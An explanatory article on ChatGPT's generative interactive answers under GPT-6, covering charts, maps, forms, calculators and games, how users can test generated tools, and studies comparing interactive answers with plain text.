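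While ChatGPT looks up Saturday's ferry timetable, a user who asked how to get to an island that day might read that ferries leave from two ports and that the northern one is easier to reach by train. ChatGPT then adds the times below. If it had only streamed the answer, the user would have seen nothing until the search was over.

OpenAI hasn't explained how it taught GPT-6 to do this. Researchers have studied a similar method called interleaved reasoning, in which a model alternates between thinking and giving parts of its answer. Uzwyshyn writes in a summary of that research that the method makes answers quicker and can make them more accurate. The researchers trained their models only on question answering and logic problems, but the models also did well on harder math and science tests. GPT-6 may use something like this, or ChatGPT may run the search and the writing as separate processes.

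An early answer can turn out to be wrong. GPT-6 might write that a museum is open on Mondays and then find a notice that it has closed for repairs. The release note mentions adding findings, but not correcting what is already on the screen. Even if ChatGPT does correct it, a user who reads the first paragraph and puts the phone away could miss the correction. The problem is worse with a tool, because a tax calculator that appears with last year's rates while ChatGPT is still looking up this year's will give precise but wrong results until the rates are updated. It would be safer for ChatGPT to start with text and hold back any tool that depends on the search until the search is finished.

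Early answering also makes claims about speed harder to interpret. Suppose a question takes 18 seconds of thinking and searching and 6 seconds of writing. Without early answering, the user sees the first words after 18 seconds and has the full answer after 24. With it, the first words might appear after 3 seconds, an 83% shorter wait, but the full answer might still take 24.

Huxiu reports that OpenAI optimised its systems and increased the new version's "search response speed" by 44%. OpenAI's release note doesn't contain this figure or any other measure of speed. It says only that users can start reading before the full answer is ready, which supports the general claim of a shorter wait.

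Huxiu attributes the 44% figure to OpenAI but doesn't explain what OpenAI measured. If a search answer used to take 10 seconds and the speed rose by 44%, it now takes about 6.9 seconds (10/1.44). If OpenAI meant that the time fell by 44%, it now takes 5.6 seconds. OpenAI could have measured the time to the first words or to the complete answer, and the comparison could be with an older model or an earlier setup of the same one.

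The 44% figure, as reported, applies to search. Huxiu mentions it in a passage about generated interfaces, so readers could easily mistake it for a measure of how fast ChatGPT builds one. A bill splitter needs no search, and OpenAI's release note includes no figure for how long one takes to appear.

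## Charts, diagrams, maps, forms and buttons

GPT-6 can fill a chart with figures the user has just pasted in, but a map requires the locations of real places, and a form requires answers the user hasn't given yet. So the elements of an interactive answer go wrong in different ways, even if they all come from the same component library.

### Charts and side-by-side comparisons

A chart suits a question about a trend or a difference in size. According to LatestLY's *ChatGPT New Feature Update*, ChatGPT's earlier interactive charts could use data from a prompt, a comparison or an uploaded file. Where the data came from affects how a user can check the chart. A user who uploaded a spreadsheet can compare the bars with it, but if GPT-6 found the figures through a search, the user needs to know the source and the date. Figures that GPT-6 recalls from its training may be out of date or wrong.

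OpenAI hasn't listed the controls on these charts. In similar software, people can usually tap a point for its exact value, hide a line or narrow the dates. Since September 28, users have been able to select a chart in ChatGPT's Health tab and get an explanation of it, based on the health information they have connected.

Even a chart with correct figures can mislead. Suppose someone asks whether rents in their town are rising, and ChatGPT finds these invented averages:

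| Year | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average monthly rent | $1,000 | $960 | $900 | no data | $940 | $980 |

The rent rose by 8.9%, from $900 in 2022 to $980 in 2025. On a bar chart with an axis that starts at $880, the 2025 bar is five times as tall as the 2022 bar, because $980 is $100 above the start of the axis and $900 is only $20 above it. People judge bars by their length, so a bar chart should start at zero. A line chart can start higher, though a narrow range on the axis will still make a small rise look steep.

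A chart's start year can determine whether it shows a rise or a fall. A chart that starts in 2022 shows rents up by 8.9%, while one that starts in 2020 shows them down by 2%, and both are accurate. A control for changing the dates would help only if GPT-6 supplied data for the earlier years.

The data also has no figure for 2023. A straight line from 2022 to 2024 passes through $920, but the real average could have been $850. If the software treats the missing figure as zero, the chart shows a sudden collapse, which looks wrong. The gap is harder to notice if the chart leaves out 2023 and spaces the other bars evenly.

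A side-by-side comparison suits a choice between a few things with the same properties, such as three laptops. GPT-6 has to find each property for every laptop, ideally from the same kind of source. If the battery life row lists the manufacturer's claim of 18 hours for one laptop and a reviewer's measurement of 11 hours for another, the two numbers aren't comparable. An empty cell in the "fingerprint reader" row could mean that the laptop doesn't have one or that GPT-6 didn't find out.

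The choice of rows in a table can decide which product looks better. A $650 laptop with a one-year guarantee looks better than a $700 laptop with a three-year guarantee if the table has a row for price and none for guarantees. The user can easily fix this by asking for another row, if they think of it.

### The bicycle diagram

According to Huxiu, the user in OpenAI's bicycle demonstration selects a part of the bicycle in a diagram, and ChatGPT highlights it and explains what it does and how it works with the other parts.

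The launch reports disagree about what the user asked. Wheatley says the user asked how to assemble the bicycle, while Huxiu says the question was about the principles of its design. The diagram suits Huxiu's version better, because someone assembling a bicycle needs the steps in order, a list of tools and a reminder to test the brakes before riding, and a picture of the finished bicycle provides little of that.

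For example, a user who has never heard of a rear derailleur, the arm that moves the chain from one sprocket to another, can select the part by its shape and read what it does. The explanation might add that a cable connects it to the shifter on the handlebar.

A labelled picture is enough for someone who only wants the derailleur's name, but a picture with twenty labels has little room for explanations. The interactive diagram can hold a paragraph about each part and show it only when the user selects that part. Highlighting can also trace the whole brake cable from the lever to the brake, while the line from a printed label touches it at only one point.

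In exchange, the user has to select the parts one at a time. A labelled picture shows all the names at once, and the user can print it and take it to the garage.

Selecting a part also doesn't show how the gears affect pedalling. With a 42-tooth front chainring, one turn of the pedals turns the rear wheel three times on a 14-tooth sprocket and one and a half times on a 28-tooth one. The diagram would need moving parts or a way to change gear to show this. The launch reports mention only selecting parts and reading about them.

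The diagram needs an outline, a name and an explanation for every part, and these have to match. If the area for "rear brake" covers the derailleur, a user who selects the derailleur gets an explanation of the rear brake, and a beginner has no way to tell that it's wrong. The diagram also has to match the user's bicycle, because some seven-speed bicycles have their gears inside the rear hub and no derailleur. ChatGPT could ask which kind the user has, or the user could attach a photo.

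### Maps and the road trip

The launch coverage mentions maps, though OpenAI's October release note doesn't. Ubergizmo's *ChatGPT Adds GPT-6 For Everyone, Featuring Dynamic Maps And Diagrams* (2026) includes them in its headline, and CHIP Online's Turkish report *ChatGPT'nin arayüzü değişiyor* (2026) lists them alongside charts and calculation tools. In OpenAI's road-trip example, the map shows a route and information about places worth a detour.

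GPT-6 can propose an itinerary, including the stops, their order and the number of nights at each. Many itineraries would be reasonable, and a model that has learned from many travel guides can probably give a decent one. The rest of the map depends on facts. An app normally gets the position of each stop from a database of places, and the roads and driving times from routing software, which uses a map of the road network and sometimes current traffic. Opening hours need to come from a recent source.

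The finished map combines all of this, so a driving time the model guessed can look as reliable as one calculated by routing software. In its release note and help article, OpenAI doesn't name a map supplier or explain how ChatGPT gets the driving times.

Small errors in driving times add up over a day. Suppose the map shows drives of 2 hours 10 minutes, 1 hour 40 minutes and 2 hours 30 minutes, separated by two one-hour stops. A traveller who leaves at 9:00 would arrive at 17:20, in time for a visitor centre that closes at 18:00. If each drive takes 15% longer than shown, the trip takes 57 minutes more and the traveller arrives at 18:17, after the centre has closed.

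Straight lines between the stops suggest that ChatGPT didn't use routing software. A line that follows the roads suggests that it did, though the times beside it could still be the model's own estimates. If the map allows it, the traveller can remove a stop to see whether the times change. Before leaving, it is worth entering the route in a navigation app, which can also account for a closed mountain pass.

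ChatGPT had maps long before GPT-6. BGR's *ChatGPT Just Got New Mapping Features*, written in early 2025 when GPT-4.5 was new, describes one that appeared unexpectedly. The writer asked for museums around Annecy, France, with those within walking distance first. ChatGPT marked them on a map that the writer could zoom, and each pin opened a short description.

The writer then tried to get another map, in the same chat and in others, and failed. This may have been because ChatGPT had by then switched from GPT-4.5 to GPT-4o after the writer reached a usage limit. The writer also couldn't ask for a list of sights and have ChatGPT put them on a map, which is the most obvious use for the feature.

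BGR's writer asked ChatGPT where the map came from. It answered that such maps typically came from Google Maps or Bing Maps, but the map on the screen looked like neither. ChatGPT can be wrong about its own features, so asking it where a GPT-6 map came from isn't a reliable check. Map suppliers usually require a credit on the map, often in a corner, so that is a better place to look.

A later redesign brought maps into spoken conversations. Digital Watch's *New ChatGPT layout blends audio, text and maps in one view* describes a single screen with voice, a scrolling transcript and maps that appear in real time.

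Intelligent UI now lets users request a format, which should fix the trouble with asking for a map. For TechRadar's *Forget downloading apps* (November 2026), Becca Caddy tried six tools of her own, on subjects from holiday planning to moral dilemmas. Nobody seems to have published a test yet that compares the maps' pins and driving times with those of a mapping service.

### Forms and buttons

Forms help when GPT-6 lacks details it needs. Someone who asks for a week of dinners may not have said how many people are eating, what they are allergic to or how much they want to spend. ChatGPT can ask in text, and a user who types easily can quickly answer in one line, such as "two adults and a toddler, no nuts, about $90". A form is better when the answers are dates or choices from a short list, or when the user might miss a question. If the allergy field is required, the user can't skip it by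 accident.

But a form limits people to the answers its maker expected. Someone who is vegetarian except for eating fish at weekends can explain that in a sentence, but not with a checkbox marked "vegetarian". A box for other comments solves most of this problem.

A form helps most when the user has to make repeated entries. Before the launch, zitongzhang098 asked on OpenAI's forum, in *Feature request*, for interfaces that ChatGPT would generate to fit the user's intent, and used workouts as an example. Someone agreed in a reply that following and updating a plan "still requires too much manual text entry". A session of five exercises with three sets each has 30 numbers to record, because each set has a weight and a number of repetitions. In a chat, the user has to type them all with enough words to show which is which. A form could start with the numbers from the plan, and the user would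 change only the few that turned out differently.

A button usually offers a next step, but buttons that look the same can do different things. A "Learn more" button beside the bicycle's brakes could open a paragraph GPT-6 has already written or send a new request. A new request would take longer and might count towards a usage limit. OpenAI says Intelligent UI has no quota of its own, but the normal limits on models and tools still apply.

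Some buttons also require personal information. On October 1, OpenAI announced one that is separate from Intelligent UI, a "Try on" button for clothes in ChatGPT's shopping results. Users who tap it take or upload a selfie, and ChatGPT generates a picture of them in the clothes. OpenAI says it saves the photo for future use and that users can change or delete it in the settings.

It is less clear what happens to the information a user enters in an Intelligent UI form. Developers can handle it in several ways, and the choice matters to the user.

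| Where the entry goes | Whether the model can use it in its next answer | What follows for the user |
|---|---|---|
| It stays in the app | No | The entry may disappear when the user reopens the chat |
| Into the conversation, as an automatic message | Yes | The entry becomes part of the chat history |
| To the company's servers, so that the app can restore the form later | Only if the app also passes it to the model | The company stores the entry even though no message appears |
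| To an outside service | Only if the service or the app passes it on | The service has a copy too |

An experimental chatbot in Hugging Face's *LLM ChatBots 3.0* shows a set of places as choices, and when the user selects Lisbon, the app automatically sends "Lisbon, Portugal" to the model as a reply. This suits a form whose answers the model needs. A bill splitter can calculate the totals inside the app without sending anything, but then the model wouldn't have them if the user asked about them.

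OpenAI's October release note and its article on GPT-6 don't specify whether ChatGPT sends form entries to the model or stores them like messages. The first place to check is "Intelligent UI in ChatGPT", a help article listed in OpenAI's index *ChatGPT*. For plugins, OpenAI describes users selecting which information in a panel they want ChatGPT to use. This suggests that the model doesn't automatically receive everything in a plugin panel, but Intelligent UI may work differently.

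Users can partly test this by entering an unusual number in a form and, without pressing the submit button, asking ChatGPT in the chat what number they entered. If ChatGPT answers correctly, the app passed the entry to the model. If it doesn't, the app may still have stored the entry somewhere.

Until OpenAI's rule is clear, it is sensible to leave out of a form anything that wouldn't belong in a message. OpenAI's help index tells customers to keep payment card data out of ChatGPT inputs. A form with a field for a card number can look like a shop's payment page, even though GPT-6 may have written it a few seconds earlier.

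### Accessibility, copying and sharing

An OpenAI help article describes ChatGPT's general display settings, including contrast, accent colours and zoom. OpenAI's release note and its article on GPT-6 don't cover how Intelligent UI works with a keyboard or a screen reader.

Ready-made components can handle basic accessibility, but GPT-6 still writes the labels. A blind cook who reaches the guest counter in the lamb roast recipe needs to hear "number of guests, 6". Without a label, the screen reader might announce only "slider, 6".

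Besides labels, the bicycle diagram needs a way for keyboard users to move from part to part and a list of the parts, in a sensible order, for screen reader users. Screen reader users can't tell which part they have selected from a change of colour alone. For a chart, the best equivalent is usually a table of the figures, and for a route it is a list of stops with distances and times. Users can ask ChatGPT for any of these in text if the interactive version doesn't work for them.

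Small screens make tables and maps harder for everyone to use. A table comparing four laptops needs five columns, including one for row names. On a phone screen about 390 points wide (designers measure screens in points), each column gets 78 points, enough for roughly ten characters. ChatGPT could let the user scroll sideways or show two laptops at a time, but both make it harder to compare all four. Pins on a map can also be too close together to tap individually.

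Some users will return to an answer when they can't look at it, such as while driving. OpenAI's help index says people can resume a voice conversation through CarPlay, Apple's system for using phone apps on a car's screen. Someone who planned a road trip by voice at home may want to continue the conversation on the road, when a map full of pins is no help. If the conversation also included a written list of stops, ChatGPT could read it aloud.

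OpenAI tells people with the older desktop apps, which lack Intelligent UI, to use ChatGPT on the web. It doesn't explain what those apps show when someone opens a conversation that contains an interactive answer.

OpenAI describes a shared link as a read-only copy of a conversation, but that description predates Intelligent UI. It's therefore unclear whether a friend who opens the link can move the sliders or only look at them, and whether they see the values the sender entered. In a bill splitter, those values could include everyone's names and what they drank. The sender can check by opening the link in a private browser window before sending it.

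Pasting an interactive answer into an email may keep the words but will almost certainly lose the controls. A screenshot keeps the appearance but shows only one state, such as the bicycle with one part highlighted or the roast for nine guests. Asking ChatGPT for a plain table or list and copying that is a safer way to keep the content.

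## Calculators, recipe planners and games, and how to check them

Unlike a chart, a calculator produces new figures from whatever the user enters, which makes it a small program. It needs inputs, a rule, a result that updates and, usually, stored state (information the program keeps from one tap to the next).

OpenAI's roast dinner demonstration has all of these. The number of guests is the input, the rule is presumably multiplication, and the result is a shopping list that changes when the user moves the guest counter. The Russian launch report *В ChatGPT появился «умный интерфейс» с калькуляторами и мини-играми прямо в чате* (Lazovsky, 2026) adds that the answer came with a cooking schedule and a checklist. The ticks are stored state. If the cook ticks "peel the potatoes" and then adds three guests, the tick should remain, even though there are now more potatoes to peel.

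By this definition the bicycle diagram isn't a tool, because selecting a part brings up an explanation without calculating anything.

How long the state has to last depends on the tool. A bill splitter only has to keep its entries until everyone has paid. A game has to update its state, including the score and whose turn it is, with every move. A training diary has to keep its entries from one month to the next.

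*OpenAI Rolls Out GPT-6 To All ChatGPT Users* (Kanchwala, 2026) lists a retirement savings calculator among OpenAI's examples of tools that users can ask for. OpenAI hasn't published the calculations behind these tools, so the worked examples below use invented numbers, except where they refer to the roast dinner.

### A retirement calculator

Someone has $10,000 saved, adds $500 at the end of every month and expects the money to grow by 6% a year for 30 years. The standard formula for the final amount is

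FV = B(1 + i)ⁿ + P × ((1 + i)ⁿ − 1) / i

FV is the future value, B is the starting balance, P is the monthly payment, i is the monthly growth rate as a decimal, and n is the number of months.

The starting balance grows by a factor of 1 + i every month for n months. The first month's payment grows for n − 1 months, and the last payment doesn't grow at all. The term with the fraction is the sum of all the payments after growth.

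If 6% a year means 0.5% a month, then i = 0.005 and n = 360. The $10,000 becomes about $60,200 and the payments become about $502,300, for a total of about $562,500. The saver paid in $190,000 of that.

But "6% a year" can also mean that the money grows by exactly 6% over twelve months. Growth of 0.5% a month comes to about 6.17% a year, because each month's growth earns growth of its own. To reach exactly 6%, i has to be about 0.00487, which lowers the total by nearly $18,000, to about $544,700, even though the user typed the same numbers.

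Other assumptions matter as well. Each row of this table changes one thing from the first row.

| Assumption | Result after 30 years |
|---|---|
| 0.5% a month, payments at the end of the month | $562,500 |
| Payments at the start of the month | $565,000 |
| 6% as the effective annual rate | $544,700 |
| A yearly fee that reduces growth from 6% to 5.5% | $508,700 |
| The result in today's money, with 2% inflation | $310,500 |

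The formulas behind these results are all correct, but GPT-6 has to choose one set of assumptions when it builds the calculator. A user who sees only three sliders and a large number can't tell which set it chose.

Of the rows in the table, inflation changes the result most. At 2% a year, prices rise by a factor of 1.81 over 30 years, so $562,500 would buy what about $310,500 buys today. The payments lose value too, and the last $500 is worth about $276 in today's money. Someone who raises the payments along with their salary would end up with more than the table shows.

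A single growth rate also leaves out the ups and downs of real investments. If the market fell 20% just before the saver retired, $562,500 would become $450,000. A calculator could show this with low, middle and high cases, but the user may have to ask for them.

### A recipe planner

A cook has a cake recipe for 4 people and needs to serve 10, so the scaling factor is 10/4 = 2.5. A planner that multiplied everything by 2.5 would produce strange instructions.

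| | For 4 | Multiplied by 2.5 | Sensible for 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flour | 300 g | 750 g | 750 g |
| Eggs | 3 | 7.5 | 7 eggs and half a beaten one, or 8 |
| Round tin | 20 cm | 50 cm | 31.6 cm, or two of 22.4 cm |
| Baking time | 35 minutes | 87.5 minutes | Somewhat over 35 minutes for the wide tin |
| Oven | 180°C | 450°C | About 180°C |

Multiplication gives the right amounts of flour and egg, but the recipe then needs 7.5 eggs, and eggs come whole. The cook can beat the eighth egg and weigh out half of it, or use all 8 and accept a slightly wetter batter. To keep the proportions exact with 8 eggs, the planner would have to scale everything by 8/3, which means 800 g of flour and enough cake for nearly 11 people.

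A cake of the same depth needs a tin with 2.5 times the area. The area of a circle depends on the square of its diameter, so the diameter grows by the square root of 2.5, about 1.58, and 20 cm becomes 31.6 cm. Multiplying the diameter itself by 2.5 would give a 50 cm tin, in which the batter would be only 40% as deep. Few kitchens have a tin of either size, so two of about 22 cm are more practical.

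No simple formula gives the baking time. Heat reaches the middle of a cake mainly through the top and bottom, so a wider cake of the same depth takes only a little longer. How much longer depends on the tin, the oven and whether two tins share a shelf. The planner can suggest when to start checking, but the cook still has to test the middle with a skewer.

The same problem is more serious for the roast dinner, because undercooked meat can make people ill. One rule of thumb for a joint is 20 minutes for every 500 g, plus 20 minutes. By that rule, a 2 kg joint of lamb for six needs 100 minutes and a 3 kg joint for nine needs 140, so the larger joint has to go in 40 minutes earlier for dinner at the same time. The launch reports mention that the shopping quantities change with the number of guests, but not whether the cooking schedule does. A user can find out by changing the guest counter and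 looking at the times. A thermometer is a better guide to whether the meat is cooked than either the schedule or the rule of thumb.

### A bill splitter

If three people split a $100 bill and each pays $33.33, the total is one cent short, while $33.34 each makes it two cents too high. Software that counts in whole cents can divide 10,000 by 3, get 3,333 with 1 left over, and add the extra cent to one person's share. If the shares don't add up to the bill, even by a cent, the splitter may be rounding in the wrong place elsewhere too.

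A bill splitter's total depends on whether it calculates the tip before or after tax. Suppose the food costs $100, the tax is $8 and the group wants to leave 20%. The tip is $20 if calculated before tax, for a total of $128, and $21.60 if calculated after tax, for a total of $129.60. People disagree about which is right, so the splitter should show which amount the percentage applies to, or let the group choose.

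When meals differ in price, a bill splitter also has to choose how to divide tax and tip. Say Ana's food cost $20, Ben's $30 and Chloe's $50, with $28 of tax and tip on top. Ana pays $29.33 if the splitter divides the $28 equally, or $25.60 if it divides it in proportion to the cost of each person's food. Both methods add up to $128, so checking the total won't show which one the splitter uses.

In *I made 4 apps with ChatGPT's Intelligent UI*, Pathak (2026) asked for a bill splitter, and ChatGPT built one in a couple of seconds that included a tip, the number of people and an option for custom shares. Pathak thought it went well but doesn't mention how the splitter handled tax or a leftover cent. Spider's Web described OpenAI's own version as working from a list of dishes instead. GPT-6 can evidently build different kinds of splitters, so a user who has checked one can't assume that the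 next follows the same rules.

### A game

Even a game as simple as noughts and crosses (tic-tac-toe) can look right and still get the rules wrong. The game has eight winning lines: three rows, three columns and two diagonals. If the program leaves out one diagonal, the players won't notice until somebody completes it and nothing happens.

The order of the checks matters too. Here X has just played in the bottom right corner:

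```
X X O
O X X
O O X
```

The move completes a diagonal and also fills the board, so a program that checks for a full board before checking for a winner will wrongly report a draw.

Restarting the game can also fail. A "New game" button has to empty the squares, reset the turn to X and clear the "game over" state. If it only empties the squares, the board looks new but may ignore every tap. A tester who played only one game and won it along the top row would find none of these mistakes.

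Games made by ChatGPT have worked fairly well. In October, Caddy asked it for five classics, including Snake, Tetris and Pong, for TechRadar's *ChatGPT can now create games you can play right inside a conversation*. All five were playable, and Snake had a speed slider. The results were more mixed when she asked for stranger versions.

Caddy asked for a maze game modelled on Pac-Man, with a surprise, such as a shifting wall or an extra ghost, each time the player collected ten orbs. In ChatGPT's version, the surprises started straight away. She still had fun with it, but someone who hadn't written the prompt would never have known that the surprises came too early.

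Her Space Invaders variant let players negotiate with the aliens as well as shoot them, and make decisions between rounds. She never got past the first level and blamed her own playing. She may well be right, but an unwinnable game would have felt much the same to her. She could have checked by asking ChatGPT to make the first level very easy and seeing whether the second one appeared.

Caddy's second Tetris game changed its rules every time she cleared a line, and it worked. A small set of ready-made game templates seems unlikely to cover that, so GPT-6 probably writes at least part of the game logic itself.

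### Faults that reviewers found in other tools

Pathak also asked for a Formula 1 app. ChatGPT produced a good-looking one with the schedule, the next race and some news, but it listed only the top three drivers and sent Pathak to the official website for the others. According to small print at the bottom, the app wouldn't update itself, so Pathak would have to run the prompt again the following week. The small print was useful because week-old standings don't look out of date.

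A coffee-brewing companion had a more obvious fault. It had coffee presets, adjustable settings, recipe steps and a journal for tasting notes, but the timer didn't work, even after Pathak had ChatGPT rebuild the whole tool. The cause isn't clear, but the fault was probably specific to this timer, because ChatGPT can build things that depend on timing. The snake in Caddy's game moved at a speed she could set.

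Kanchwala reports that OpenAI admits there is "still work ahead" on GPT-6's design judgement, which includes choosing the layout and controls. A timer that doesn't work is a different kind of fault, because putting a timer in a brewing guide was a good design decision. A reviewer looking at a screenshot would have approved of it.

Another risk is inaccurate data. In *Το δωρεάν εργαλείο του ChatGPT δημιουργεί εφαρμογές στη στιγμή για όλους στην Ελλάδα*, an article for the Greek site Techmaniacs, Koumpouras (2026) had ChatGPT build a calculator to compare the cost of two telecoms companies' offers. The article advises users to supply the exact figures if they want accurate results.

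In an invented example, one broadband offer costs $30 a month with the first three months free, and a rival costs $27 a month with no free months. Over 24 months, the first costs $630 and the rival $648. If GPT-6 misses the free months, the calculator will show $720 for the first offer and make the rival look cheaper, even though the arithmetic is correct.

### Checking a tool before relying on it

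A few minutes of checking will find most of the mistakes described so far. This is worth doing before making a decision about a pension, though not for a game of Snake.

1. Read the assumptions. These include rates, dates, units and any value that was already filled in. If the tool doesn't show them, ask ChatGPT to list them and to give the source of any figure it looked up.
2. Try a case with a known answer, such as one that is easy to work out by hand or one from a printed recipe.
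3. Try zero and extreme values. Programs often fail there because their makers had ordinary values in mind.
4. Change one input at a time, and decide beforehand whether the result should go up, down or stay the same.
5. Ask for the formula, and use it to work through one case separately.

The table applies these steps to the worked examples.

| Tool | Test | Correct result | Likely fault if it fails |
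|---|---|---|---|
| Retirement calculator | Growth of 0% | $190,000 | No separate rule for zero |
| Retirement calculator | No monthly payments, 12 years | $20,100 to $20,500 | Months and years mixed up |
| Recipe planner | 8 servings | 600 g of flour, 6 eggs | Scaling from the wrong number of servings |
| Recipe planner | 10 servings, then back to 4 | 300 g of flour, 3 eggs | Scaling from amounts it has already rounded |
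| Bill splitter | $100, three people, no tip | Shares that add up to exactly $100 | Rounding each share separately |
| Bill splitter | One person | The whole bill | Adding the user to the number entered |
| Noughts and crosses | A win on the last empty square | A win | Checking for a draw first |

The 12-year test works because money growing at 6% a year doubles in about 12 years. Where the result falls in the range depends on which meaning of "6% a year" the calculator uses, so the test also reveals one of the hidden assumptions.

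Testing the calculator at 0% growth is useful because the formula divides by i, which is then zero, and dividing by zero gives an error. A well-written program handles this case separately by adding up the payments. If the calculator shows an error at 0%, its result at 6% may still be correct, but it would be sensible to test the calculator more thoroughly.

Changing one input at a time makes a wrong result easier to trace. If the saver doubles the monthly payment to $1,000, the total should rise by about $502,300 but not double, because the starting balance grows as before. If the total does double, the calculator is treating the starting balance and the payments as one amount. That error would be hard to notice if the saver had also moved the growth slider.

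*Make ChatGPT build you a calculator instead of giving you a lecture* (Komando, 2026) gives a real example of the formula check. Komando's sister was considering two five-hour days of consulting at $30 an hour, and ChatGPT built a calculator with sliders for the hours, rate, taxes and mileage. The suggested prompt asks for the formula underneath so the user can check it. The pay comes to $300. After $90 in taxes (30%) and $27.50 a day for petrol and parking, $155 is left. Komando counts four hours of driving as work, which brings the total to 14 hours and the sister's earnings to $11.07 an hour.

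The arithmetic is right, and laying it out shows the choices behind it. One is to count the driving time, without which the same $155 works out at $15.50 an hour. Another is to tax the full $300. If the sister could deduct the petrol and parking first, she would keep $171.50, or $12.25 an hour. A quick test of the tool is to set the taxes, costs and driving time to zero, which should return the result to $30 an hour.

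The formula GPT-6 gives when asked can differ from the one the calculator uses, because GPT-6 writes the explanation as text while the calculator runs on whatever rule GPT-6 gave it. A correct formula could therefore make a faulty calculator look reliable, so the last step includes working through a case separately, ideally outside ChatGPT. For the retirement example, typing =FV(0.06/12, 360, -500, -10000) into a spreadsheet gives about $562,483. The minus signs mark money that the saver pays in.

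### Changing, saving and publishing a tool

Users can change a tool by asking in the chat. Caddy asked ChatGPT to turn plain Snake into a neon version with moving obstacles and power-ups. ChatGPT first gave her the code, and she had to ask again for a game she could play. For Pathak's trip planner, ChatGPT offered a three-day food itinerary for Goa, asked which areas and activities Pathak preferred, and then provided a revised plan and a budgeting tool for two.

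A request for one change can alter other things. Someone who asks for an inflation slider may get a calculator that also moves payments to the start of the month. To check for this, the user can record one result before the change, then enter the same values afterwards with inflation set to zero. If the result is different, something else has changed.

Saving what the user enters is much harder. Pathak's tasting notes lasted only for the current session. Komando warns that slider settings don't carry over to a new chat and recommends taking a screenshot of the result. Pathak also found no single place for all of a user's tools, so anyone who wants last month's bill splitter has to find the conversation it was in.

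Before the launch, one user had asked for entries that ChatGPT would keep. In the August 2026 forum request about workouts, zitongzhang098 described a card with editable weights and repetitions, a rest timer and fields for pain and effort. Most of all, the user wanted ChatGPT to be able to use the entries later to compare sessions and adjust future plans. The user also wanted to edit the card by tapping it or by telling ChatGPT what to change. The only commitment in the reply was to log the request for the team.

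Intelligent UI arrived within two months and can produce the buttons and fields on that card. Judging by Pathak's journal, it doesn't keep the entries the way the request described. Someone who uses ChatGPT to plan workouts could fill in the card at the gym, but would be wise to copy the numbers into a message or a spreadsheet before leaving.

OpenAI's documentation for outside developers describes a way for their apps to save the state of an interface inside ChatGPT and restore it. Since OpenAI already has the technique, Intelligent UI may lack it because OpenAI chose to leave it out or hasn't finished the work.

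Users can also publish through other features, such as Sites, where they can describe a calculator again and put it at its own web address. According to OpenAI's release notes, owners and editors on the Plus and Pro plans have been able to edit and republish sites since September 29. Owners can also set up scheduled tasks, which might suit something like Pathak's Formula 1 app. In mid-October, OpenAI removed the fixed limit on how many sites Plus and Pro users can create.

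Pages, which OpenAI introduced the same day as the editing feature, are documents that can contain charts and interactive content. Several people can work on the same page, so one could suit a household budget. Eligible users on the Pro, Business and Enterprise plans can use pages. A user can turn a conversation into a page, but it is unclear from the release notes whether a calculator in that conversation still works afterwards.

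The most reliable way to preserve a tool that exists only in a chat is to save the prompt, the formula, the values entered and the result. ChatGPT can use these to rebuild the tool, and entering the old values again will show whether the new version gives the same result.

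## Whether interactive answers serve people better than text

OpenAI hasn't published any evidence that people do better with Intelligent UI than with text. It evaluated the interfaces that GPT-6 generates but released no scores. Its figure of 1.2 billion weekly users covers everyone who uses ChatGPT, not just those who get interactive answers. Reviewers such as Pathak and Caddy each tried a handful of tools, and nobody seems to have compared interactive answers with text answers to the same questions.

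Yan Bin, a research director at the advisory firm Gartner, told Huxiu that generated interfaces are still at a trial stage and that their reliability remains to be seen. Yan advised companies to treat them as a reference, not as a basis for key decisions. Huxiu also reports that some software engineers on the forum Hacker News worry that too many visuals and forms will make dense information slower to take in.

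Studies of similar systems give a better idea of what to expect. The largest measure which answer people prefer. Smaller ones, mostly from 2026, measure what people get done or learn, which is closer to the question of whether interactive answers serve them better than text.

### Which answers people prefer

Leviathan, Valevski and colleagues (2026) at Google tested a system that turns any request into a complete web page. The system, described in *Generative UI*, uses a Gemini model with access to search and image generation. An early version had about 3,000 words of instructions, which told the model to build an interactive app even for a question like "what's the time?". Small programs then repaired common faults in the model's code.

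For the test, the researchers took 100 questions that people had asked on LMArena, a site for comparing chatbots, and dropped eight that seemed nonsensical or sensitive. They also chose 100 questions of their own, from earthquake preparation to whether 897 is a prime number. Raters compared the generated page with four alternatives:

- plain text from a model
- text with headings, lists and tables (known as markdown, the usual format of a chatbot's answer)
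- the top Google search result
- a page by a freelance web developer, who typically spent three to five hours on it for $100 to $130

Two raters judged each result. On the LMArena questions, they preferred the generated page to formatted text 82.8% of the time, and formatted text 13.9% of the time. Raters preferred the freelancers' work to the model's in 50.0% of comparisons, and the model's in 35.3%.

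The paper doesn't break down the results by topic, but the generated pages won by a larger margin on the questions that Google chose. Several of those, such as "Visual history of Chemistry" and "maze generator and solver", were practically requests for something visual or interactive.

A page often took a minute or two to generate, though showing it in stages roughly halved the wait. Code errors occurred occasionally but had been much more common with older models. Among the LMArena pages, 29% of those from Gemini 2.0 Flash had output errors, and none of those from Gemini 3 did.

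*Generative Interfaces for Language Models* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a more elaborate system built at Stanford and Georgia Tech. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 first listed what the interface needed, then described its screens and how each control should respond, and then wrote the code. It also wrote a marking scheme for each question, scored several versions and improved the best one. It repeated this until a version scored 90 out of 100 or it had completed five rounds, which could take several minutes.

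Claude 3.7 also wrote the 100 test questions, which covered ten subjects. The researchers recruited 428 raters, all regular chatbot users with at least a bachelor's degree. Three raters compared each pair of answers, and the majority decided which was better.

In a second test, 76 people each supplied five questions of the kind they normally ask a chatbot, then compared an interface with a text answer to each question. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash produced both versions.

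| Test | Preferred the interface | Preferred text | No preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google, LMArena questions | 82.8% | 13.9% | 3.3% |
| Google, its own questions | 90.5% | 6.5% | 3.0% |
| Stanford, against text from Claude 3.7 | 84% | 12% | 4% |
| Stanford, against text from GPT-4o | 69% | 30% | 1% |
| Stanford, participants' own questions | 50.8% | 41.1% | 8.2% |

The 84% probably overstates the interfaces' advantage. About a quarter of Claude's text answers came with an artifact (a separate document or small app), which the researchers removed to keep the comparison to text. An answer that relied on its artifact would look incomplete without it. The comparison with OpenAI's GPT-4o doesn't have this problem.

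The last row is the most relevant to ChatGPT, because people were judging answers to questions they really ask. The interface won on 193 questions, lost on 156 and tied on 31. If the 349 decided comparisons were independent, chance alone would produce a gap that large about one time in twenty. Each person judged five, so the comparisons weren't quite independent and the result is weaker than that. Chen and colleagues call it a clear advantage, which seems too strong.

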